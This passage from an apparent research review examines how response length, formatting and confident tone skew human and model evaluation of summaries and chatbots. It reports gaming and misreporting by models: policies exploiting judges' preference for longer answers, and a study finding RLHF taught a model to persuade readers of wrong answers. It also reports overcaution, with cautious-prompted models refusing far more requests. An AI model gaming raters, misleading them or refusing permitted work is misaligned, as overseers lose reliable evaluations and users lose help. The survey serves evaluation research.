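With a limit of 100 words, a summary of 90 to 100 words receives the full reward of 1. A 30-word summary is 60 words below the 90-word threshold, so it receives exp(−0.3), or about 0.74. A 130-word summary receives the same reward.

Training with the distance-based reward raised the share of Llama-3.2-1B outputs that met the length instructions from 34 to 61 percent. A reward that stayed flat within the permitted range reached 71 percent, but it did not encourage use of the available space. For Gemma-3-1B, the distance-based reward did better than the flat one on every measure of length.

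None of these rewards depends on the summary's content. A 95-word summary full of invented facts would earn as much as an excellent one, so developers need to combine a length target with some measure of quality. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for covering the topics of the source documents and gives it twice the weight of the length reward. In early trials, some summaries had been up to five times the target length. The length reward penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally, so with a target of 200 tokens, summaries of 100 and 300 tokens both earn exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. All of the paper's models trained by reinforcement learning used the length reward, so the results don't show how much it contributed to quality.

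A length penalty that is too strong can damage both coverage and fluency. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), one model learned to summarize passages for another. As the researchers gave the length penalty more weight, the summaries became denser, with fewer function words such as "the" and "of". *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment for Semantic Job Search* (2025) describes a summarizer that shortens job descriptions for a search system. The researchers believed that when they pushed it to remove about 94 percent of the text, it had to drop information because it could no longer express everything in so few words. A summarizer trained this way may satisfy a length check but be less useful to a reader.

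The table includes two corrections from earlier sections that researchers apply after judgment, for comparison with the controls that act sooner.

| Control | Where it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget instruction | During rating | Raters must imagine what a good summary of each length would contain |
| Rule against minor details | During rating | It doesn't clearly cover repetition or wordy phrasing |
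| Hard limit with truncation | During generation and before rating | Summaries can still differ greatly in length below the limit |
| Selecting summaries of similar length | Before rating | It can discard most of the data |
| Word target with repeated revision | Before rating | Revision changes content as well as length |
| Counting only wins over summaries of similar length | During training | It ignores quality differences between summaries of very different lengths |
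| Length target or penalty in the reward | During training | It can reward the right length regardless of content, or force out useful words |
| Regression on length | After rating | It can remove credit for useful coverage along with any bias |
| Length penalty on a fact-matching score | After rating | It treats the reference's length as the most a summary should need |

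## Which lessons about length reached chatbot evaluation

Regression on length has spread further than the other length controls that summarization researchers developed. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to estimate which summary people would prefer at equal length. By late 2026, Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, applied a similar regression by default. Chatbot evaluators have used target lengths, budget instructions and tight output limits much less.

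### From summaries to dialogue

An early use of the regression on dialogue appears in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, in which a team at Google compared policies trained on human feedback with policies trained on a language model's feedback. The team cites Stiennon and colleagues for both the problem and the method. For each pair of policies, it fitted:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × L(A) / L(B)

As in the 2020 regression, P is the probability that a rater prefers A's response, L is length (here in characters), and setting the length ratio to 1 gives the estimate for responses of equal length.

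Stiennon and colleagues had used one length effect for all policies, while the Google team let it vary from pair to pair. The Google team also used the length ratio itself instead of its logarithm. On that scale, doubling the length is a change of +1 and halving it is a change of −0.5, so the estimate can depend slightly on which policy is labeled A.

The table shows how often human raters preferred the first policy in each pair, before and after the adjustment.

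| Comparison | Summaries, before | Summaries, after | Helpful dialogue, before | Helpful dialogue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback vs. supervised | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback vs. supervised | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| AI feedback vs. human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The length adjustment removed about half of the human-feedback policy's lead over the supervised model for summaries, but only about a fifth for dialogue. The dialogue responses may have differed less in length, or raters may have cared less about it.

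The team also rated how often responses were harmless. Adjusting for length raised this rate from 76 to 78 percent for the policy trained on human feedback and from 88 to 91 percent for the one trained on AI feedback, so length had not inflated their scores.

Correcting for length mattered most for a third set of preferences, from Stanford. Neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement on it after the correction, though the team might otherwise have reported a success.

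### How much of the training gain came with length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites six earlier works that had noticed longer outputs after training on preferences, starting with the 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues. It says these works largely dismissed the growth as a side effect of the training algorithm, which is unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who had estimated how much it mattered. The six do not include OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model for following instructions, or Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, although Singhal and colleagues cite both as examples of training on preferences. Their absence doesn't show whether either paper controlled for length.

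Singhal and colleagues trained small language models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of conversations with artificially generated preferences. The researchers sorted outputs into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They then calculated:

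share of gain not due to length = average gain within groups / overall gain

| Preferences | Average tokens before and after training | Overall reward gain | Gain within groups | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the researchers compared answers of similar length. But training had lengthened the answers so much that few length groups contained many answers from both before and after training. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model kept the lengths closer, and the share of the improvement not due to length was then 15 percent for WebGPT, 57 percent for Stack and 19 percent for RLCD.

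These shares describe scores from a reward model, so they do not show how well length would explain human preferences. The method also counts the effect of any useful content in longer responses as an effect of length.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for approaching a target length. Model judges preferred the resulting policies to the supervised model 56 percent of the time for WebGPT, 59 percent for Stack and 64 percent for RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for policies trained with the usual reward model.

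Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences in the WebGPT result. The policy rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens, while the one trained with the usual reward averaged 230 and did barely better. Picking the longest of eight outputs from the supervised model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model ruled out repetitive filler, so adding description was the easiest way to write more. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's WebGPT outputs grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53 percent.

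As in the summarization study, the reward model amplified a mild preference for length in the data. The preferred WebGPT answer was the longer one only 55.7 percent of the time, but within sets of eight answers to the same question, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72.

The researchers tried to correct the length bias by balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy averaged 148 tokens and model judges preferred it to the standard one 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance. On RLCD, the balanced reward model still strongly favored longer responses, and the resulting policy did worse than the standard one.

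### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark introduced in 2023, has a model judge compare a chatbot's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its designers did not control for length at first because they had found that people, like the model judge, tended to prefer longer responses. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models give longer responses.

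Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, responded with a regression. Written in the same form as the 2020 one, it is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ(model) − θ(baseline) + φ × tanh(d / s) + difficulty term

Here P is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response, d is the difference in length between the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The difficulty term accounts for the baseline doing better on some instructions than on others. Because tanh levels off, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96. To estimate the win rate at equal length, the researchers set the length term to 0 and average the predictions over all instructions.

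"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for length by asking models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, had a win rate of 22.9 percent when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked for detail. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Some of the remaining loss for concise answers may be deserved.

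The correction also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. A preference-tuned version of Mistral, whose responses were longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

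After the length correction, the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (now Arena) across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's operators did not yet adjust its ratings for length, so the correction brought the judge closer to people who could still favor longer answers. This suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than people did, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

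The researchers also tried dividing the win rate by a function of length, much as Sun and colleagues had divided summary scores by those of a baseline. This gave a correlation of 0.96, and scores still depended more on how wordy a model was.

A length correction applied after judging can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent. Because the regression at first attributed the losses to shortness, it estimated a win rate of 25.9 percent at equal length. Restricting how much the length term could explain reduced the estimate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the ordinary win rate. A minimum response length would have prevented this.

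Dubois and colleagues present their method as an application of causal inference. They do not cite the 2020 summarization study, but they do cite Singhal and colleagues, who discuss it. Dubois and colleagues may well have arrived at nearly the same equation independently, since adding a suspected confound to a regression is standard practice in statistics.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena predicts these votes from each chatbot's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, which Hu and colleagues also used to compare features of summaries. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the length and formatting of the answers to the prediction:

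ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a chatbot's strength after the adjustment. The four z terms measure differences between the answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, the calculation starts with:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then put all four measures on a common scale to compare their effects.

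Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If two chatbots are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, by one standard deviation on this scale, the longer answer has a 56 percent chance of winning. That is a modest advantage in a single vote, but it can move a chatbot many places when ratings are close. These are some of the changes in overall rank:

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
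|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Although length had the largest coefficient, formatting affected Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini more. Summarization studies had little reason to consider formatting, because a two-sentence summary has no headers or bullet points. A chatbot evaluation that controlled only for length would have missed much of the effect of presentation.

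LMSYS cites length-controlled AlpacaEval as a recent use of the technique, but no work on summarization. Like the 2020 regression, LMSYS's adjustment can't separate useful length, such as step-by-step reasoning, from padding. LMSYS hoped to measure the effect of length in randomized trials.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) then applied style control to a benchmark that uses a model judge, and again found that length was the most influential feature.

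### Public leaderboards in late 2026

Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*, so users see adjusted ratings unless they choose otherwise. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the rankings, still listed the text leaderboard as "style control, default view" in late October 2026.

Arena's operators have also used the regression to correct for other influences. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for the number of emoji in an answer and how positive or negative it sounds. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two more terms, for votes that Arena had begun to collect during ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

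Other arenas have copied the method. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, uses Arena's style control, which it traces to length-controlled AlpacaEval. It warns against treating an adjusted rating as a pure measure of a model's skill.

Huang and his co-authors used style control in an experiment that also shows how human votes can lead to longer answers. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and a website compared the chatbots, and the longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it.

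The agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its chatbot's median answer length from 61 to 508 tokens. In scores adjusted for style, the chatbot trailed a version trained by NVIDIA by 207 points before the change and 35 points after it. These gaps mean that, if both chatbots' answers had the same style, NVIDIA's version would have won about 77 percent of votes before the change and 55 percent after it.

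If the adjustment fully removed the effect of length, the content must have improved greatly, which is plausible because 61 tokens leave little room to answer many questions well. But the regression assumes the same length effect for every chatbot. Hu and colleagues found that raters particularly disliked very short summaries, and if voters felt the same about very short answers, a single length effect would not fully correct for that dislike.

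The effects also changed between rounds. The length coefficient was 0.169 in the first round, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 0.394 in the second. The list coefficients were 0.294 and 0.222, far above the 0.031 that LMSYS had found in 2024. An arena therefore needs to estimate these effects from its own votes and keep updating the estimates.

### Model judges compared with people

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages to test whether model judges favor longer responses more than people do. Paid annotators and 12 model judges assessed each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

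On average, the judges favored the longer response 64.9 percent of the time, while people did so 60.2 percent of the time. Ten of the 12 judges favored length more than people did, and GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, at 11.3 percentage points. For overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the responses were within 25 percent of each other in length. When one response was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. When annotators called a pair a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 69 percent of the time.

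Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were the only judges that favored length less than people did, by about 2 points each. This probably reflects unreliable verdicts rather than better judgment. Both models often failed to give a valid verdict, and for 46 percent of pairs Qwen2.5-7B chose the response shown first both before and after the order was swapped. A judge that picks by position or at random will choose the longer response half the time, which is less often than people do.

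GPT-5 is a more convincing exception because it nearly always gave a valid verdict. In English it favored longer responses 4.4 points less than people did, although on average across the seven languages it favored them more than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored length less than people did in Hindi and Yoruba. A correction that always assumes the judge favors length too much could therefore make some judges less accurate.

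Only one annotator labeled each pair, so the human figures partly reflect individual taste. The judge models were also much weaker than the best models available when the study appeared, and newer judges may behave differently.

### Target lengths, budgets and limits

All of these chatbot corrections come after the judging. AlpacaEval and Arena compare answers of whatever length the chatbots write, then use regression to estimate the results at equal length. By contrast, DUC gave every summarizer the same maximum length, and Wu et al. asked labelers to judge each summary given its length.

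Chatbot evaluation didn't adopt the budget instruction either. Arena users vote for the better answer. The annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' study had five criteria, none of which was conciseness. A padded answer could lose on naturalness or overall quality, but the annotators couldn't record its wordiness separately.

Chatbot evaluations still limit output length, but mainly as a technical safeguard against runaway output. Huang and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, compared with 48 for OpenAI's summaries in 2020. A cap that high does little to make answers comparable, since even the chatbot whose answers had grown to a median of 508 tokens could have written four times as much.

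A few studies did try to account for length. Google researchers thought it would be more principled to train all policies to write responses of similar length, but in their 2023 dialogue comparison they adjusted the results afterwards instead. Zarei and colleagues enforced equal lengths, but for summaries. Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward during training. On WebGPT and Stack, training then failed to raise the reward at all, and on RLCD the outputs became shorter but model judges rated them worse.

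### Whether longer answers are better

One defense of leaving response length open is that the right length depends on the request. Naming the capital of Peru takes one word, while a week's itinerary there may take a page. Any single limit would be too generous for the first or too strict for the second.

This is a good argument against setting one target length for all responses, but a weaker one against the budget instruction, which doesn't depend on any length being correct. A rater could still judge whether a 300-word itinerary uses its 300 words well. But the instruction's known weaknesses would matter more in chat, where requests vary much more than summaries do and a user may want only one word. Evaluators could instead set a length for each request, at least when the user asks for "two sentences" or "a detailed plan".

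A second defense is that longer answers win because they are better. Mikhailov and colleagues' study provides some support for this. Its annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts when necessary and explained their choices in writing, so they were probably not just choosing the answer that looked more substantial. In English, they favored the longer response 61 percent of the time for overall quality and 59 percent for relevance (whether the response completed the user's request), but 50 percent for naturalness and truthfulness. If length had simply improved their impression of everything, those last two figures should have been above 50 percent too. This is not a strong test, however, because ties pull the figures toward 50 percent, and across all languages the annotators declared a tie on truthfulness 72 percent of the time.

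The preference also varied widely between languages. When judging overall quality, annotators favored the longer response 58 percent of the time in Norwegian and 87 percent in Hindi. The models and the number of comparisons also differed between languages, so differences between annotators may explain little of the gap. Still, the gap casts doubt on any general rule about how much people value length.

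Other results are harder to reconcile with the claim that longer answers are better. Balancing the Stack data produced answers just over half as long as the standard policy's, and model judges preferred them. If those judges favored longer answers, as most judges in the later study did, the shorter answers won despite that bias. On the Stanford preferences, adjusting for length eliminated the gains from training. The policies may have learned only to write more, or the adjustment may have removed credit for useful detail.

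None of these studies showed people the same chatbot answer with and without padding. Length and content varied together in the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, as they note, and also in the Arena votes. A randomized trial like those LMSYS proposed could show some users a concise answer, others the same answer with padding, and others a version with additional useful facts. If users preferred the version with more facts to the concise answer, but did not prefer the padded one, the regression would be underrating longer answers.

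## Which lessons about fluency reached chatbot evaluation

Translation researchers learned to show raters the source text, ask them about meaning separately from style, and have them mark errors one by one. Chatbot evaluators have only partly adopted each of these practices. One reason is that many chatbot answers have no source text.

### Answers with no source to check

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long the bridge will be closed, and it replies, "The bridge will close on Monday because inspectors have found two cracks." Any rater can see at once that the sentence reads well. Someone rating it as a translation could also find the mistake by reading the German source, but someone rating it as a chatbot answer has only the question, and must already know about the closure or look for a notice from the city.

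Answers that make more claims take longer to check. If each of 20 claims takes a minute to look up, checking the answer takes 20 minutes, while reading it may take only one or two. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that people comparing long factual answers can easily miss a single false statement and may judge by writing style instead. They expect the same of people judging code in a programming language they don't know.

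Some chat tasks have a source text, such as summarizing an attached report, answering a question about an attached contract, or translating a passage. Raters can compare each sentence of the response with the source, so the older methods for judging faithfulness and coverage apply directly. Evaluators who don't show raters the source in these cases do so to save money rather than because chat poses a new problem.

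### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative in some cases and did not set a tone in others. Crowd workers then looked for seven kinds of error in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves as a standard of comparison.

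The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the request: crowd | Misstated the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

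The crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is only two or three answers, and they knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is too large for either problem to explain easily.

The crowd workers probably did little checking. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

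The crowd workers also missed most cases where an answer misstated the request, so the lack of a source cannot be the whole explanation. For the news summaries, they had the source on the screen because the request contained the entire article.

Assertiveness also differs from fluency, since a hesitant answer can be grammatical. In an earlier part of the study, only about 1 percent of the answers had grammar or spelling errors, too few to test fluency. That part did show how a general impression can affect other judgments. When the researchers paired some answers with the wrong request, which made them irrelevant but no less true, the crowd workers marked more factual errors in them.

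Hosking and colleagues cite research on summarization, including Liu and colleagues' finding that length confounds ratings of summaries. They cite no research on translation evaluation, although translation researchers had dealt with much the same problem for decades.

### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested fluency more directly by planting errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and severity of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They edited answers that did not follow the instructions. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. A sample of 200 pairs was also judged by 20 people the researchers called experts, who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries.

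The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling errors, facts correct | 1041 | 1138 |
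| Grammatical errors, facts correct | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Wu and Aji emphasize that judges preferred false answers to ungrammatical or short ones. The evidence about grammar is weak for the crowd workers, whose ratings put answers with major factual errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, an expected score of 51 percent. The effect of length was larger, at 55 points, or 58 percent.

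The crowd workers hardly distinguished between any of the longer answers. Even the correct answer had an expected score of only 59 percent against the one with major errors, though those errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Someone who accepts this has probably failed to read carefully, more than been misled by good prose, although the researchers made everyone wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

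The experts' ratings are good evidence that people can put facts first. Those ratings imply that an ungrammatical answer with correct facts would score 78 percent against a fluent one with major errors, and that a short correct answer would score 69 percent against the same fluent one. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair. As few as 28 of their comparisons included a given kind of answer, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a rating gap of 216 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

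Wu and Aji explicitly borrow from translation research, unlike Hosking and colleagues. They cite its separation of fluency from adequacy, and they model their separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language on MQM, a framework for labeling translation errors.

Rating accuracy separately worked well for GPT-4 as a judge. In its overall ratings, answers with major factual errors scored 861 points and answers with bad grammar 771, but in its accuracy ratings they scored 794 and 1018. A separate accuracy rating helps little if the rater hasn't checked the facts, and it did not work for the crowd workers. When they rated only accuracy, short answers with major errors received 955 points, almost as many as the 963 for short correct answers.

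### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, several research groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by training their own imitations. They had 71 crowd workers compare the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, with three ratings for each.

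Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not close the gap.

The models had mainly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the original model's answer also had one 13 percent of the time, and the imitation's had one 81 percent of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 classified as authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation both compared two machine learning methods using an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the researchers judged the imitation's to be completely wrong.

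The study doesn't measure how many errors the raters missed, because they judged answers to 255 requests and the factual test was a separate task. The imitations had also become much better at following instructions, and raters could reasonably reward that. Part of the drop from 20 to 15 may come from the test format, since the researchers suspect that training on conversations conflicts with giving the short answers the test requires. Their conclusion that crowd workers overlooked factual weaknesses is plausible, but the planted errors in Wu and Aji's study are better evidence for it.

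Gudibande and colleagues concluded that evaluation increasingly requires experts in the subject. This conclusion is familiar to translation researchers, although the paper cites no research on evaluating translations or summaries.

### How often raters catch polished errors

Findeis and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They had a language model write two long answers to each of 100 factual questions, then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair without altering the style. Three non-expert raters judged every pair. They declared a tie 18 percent of the time and otherwise chose the more accurate answer 77 percent of the time, so they picked the right answer in about 63 percent of all cases and the wrong one in about 19 percent.

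This is well above chance, but the test made errors easier to detect than they would be in a single answer. If two similar answers give different dates for the same event, the rater knows which date to look up. And because both answers were equally well written, the test can't show how often raters would have chosen a false answer for its better prose.

Having the source doesn't help evaluators much if they don't have time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The readers had three minutes, far too little to read the whole passage carefully. They accepted 41 percent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with a reward model and 65 percent afterwards, although the model had not become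 more accurate.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports a serious flaw in the training. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The policy received an excerpt that was too short to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. When the critics gave both models the full text and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With the other changes but without the full text, the model learned to do little more than guess.

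The critics tested only one of the two reward models used for this task and did not repeat the human study. Their results make it doubtful that ordinary training has the effect Wen and colleagues describe. But the readers accepted most of the polished wrong arguments, however the model came to write them. The flaw also illustrates the danger of judging without a source, because a reward model that can't check an answer against the text will reward whatever sounds right.

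Experience and attitude also affect how well people judge a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to find answers to questions. When its first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while digital literacy helped. People with more trust did better when the first answer was right. Evaluators could therefore get different results from the same answers by recruiting more skeptical raters.

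### Finding a source after the fact

An evaluator can make up for a missing source by finding one for each claim. Findeis and colleagues built a model judge that does this in several steps:

1. It splits each answer into single factual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. It searches the web and decides whether the results support the claim.
4. It compares the two answers with the results of these checks at hand.

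The method takes facts from the answer itself, rather than from a reference as in Liu and colleagues' fact matching, and checks them against the web instead of the source. It therefore measures accuracy but not coverage.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the more accurate answer 63 percent of the time without web search and 81 percent with it. When a more elaborate prompt had the judge write its own answer first, search raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 percent, so most of the improvement was available without searching. GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer judges may know more of the facts or search better. The method also doesn't separately verify what the web pages say, a weakness that better models may not entirely remove.

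People benefit from similar help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models, tested several ways of labeling preferences against labels that people had verified. On two groups of tasks, people working without language models agreed with the verified labels 81 and 76 percent of the time, while labels from a language model guided by human judgments and similar examples agreed 93 and 84 percent of the time. The advantage over people working alone was greatest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check the answer.

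Showing a source next to a claim may not reveal every error. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which a chatbot makes ten claims about a data set, four of them false. Some participants see citations, some see the code behind the claims, and some see neither. Two of the false claims misread a correct calculation, so a reader can catch them by comparing the claim with the result. In the other two, the code leaves out a step, for example by counting people of all ages when the claim is about those aged 45 to 70. These claims match their calculated results, so a reader has to notice the missing step.

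### Marking errors in chat answers

Some chatbot evaluations ask raters to look for errors, though usually in less detail than MQM. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers answered yes or no for each kind of error, without marking where it was or how serious it was. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat reported after each request whether they had noticed "any incorrect content, flaws or gaps", and briefly described any problem. Such descriptions can explain what went wrong better than scores can, but they are hard to combine across thousands of answers.

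Looking for errors may also change how raters score an answer as a whole. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from the people who had checked for errors and from a separate group who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors in almost every error category. The researchers attribute this to priming, and error span annotation in translation depends on the same effect. But the first group provided both the errors and the scores, so a rater who disliked an answer could have marked it down on both. The comparison therefore can't establish that looking for errors made the scores more accurate.

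Marking the exact passages that contain errors is difficult even with a source. For the short hotel descriptions in *Real-World Summarization*, the overlap between two people's error marks was only about 0.28 to 0.34 on the more lenient of two measures, where 1 means identical marks. Raters of an open chat answer would also have to decide what the facts are, so they would probably agree even less.

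Language models could make error marking cheaper. *LLMs as Span Annotators* compared models with skilled people on translations, texts generated from data, and propaganda. The models made mistakes about as often as skilled crowd workers, at a fraction of the cost per mark, but agreed only moderately with the human annotators. Translations and texts generated from data both have a source, so these results may not apply to answers without one.

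### Lessons lost, unaffordable or unsuitable

Some lessons never reached chatbot evaluators because they belonged to a different research community. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), who include the first author on WMT's 2025 report, make this argument in *Déjà Vu* about evaluating language models in many languages. They blame "traditionally disjoint research streams" and the speed of development.

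Kreutzer and colleagues take one example from the dispute over human parity, in which translated test sentences had made a machine look better than it was. Most tests of multilingual chatbots still use requests translated from English. To test the effect of translation, they translated 250 requests into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare two models' answers. One model's average lead in win rate was 0.18 with the original requests and grew by between 0.02 and 0.14 with the translated ones, depending on the translation system. Chatbot evaluators could use requests originally written in each language, so this lesson does seem to have been overlooked.

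About 1,500 source sentences are usually enough to rank even closely matched translation systems, but most multilingual tests of generated text have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

Chatbot researchers did know early about asking separate questions about accuracy. Wu and Aji proposed them in 2023, and Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators rated truthfulness separately in 2026. The obstacle is the time it takes to answer such questions properly. Those annotators spent 12 minutes on each pair, or about 440 hours in all. An Arena user asking a question for free is unlikely to check the answers that carefully, and Arena's style control has no term for whether an answer is true.

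Cost also explains why chatbot evaluations rarely use experts. A translation evaluator can hire a few professionals for each language pair, but a chatbot evaluation may need experts in subjects as different as tax law and heart medication. Experts would be easier to hire for an evaluation limited to one subject, as in the studies of clinical summaries.

Adding up error penalties works poorly for open questions, even when it is affordable. In translation, leaving out part of the sentence counts as an error. An answer to an open question has no fixed content, so a chatbot can make very few errors by saying very little. In Hosking and colleagues' study, telling models to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent. The answers the cautious models did give contained fewer factual errors, which the researchers attribute to the answers being shorter and making fewer claims.

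Hosking and colleagues counted an unjustified refusal as an error, but their method would not penalize a vague two-sentence answer. An evaluator would also need to decide what a good answer to each question should contain. This is much easier when the user has attached a document, because raters can list its important facts in advance and check which ones the answer includes.
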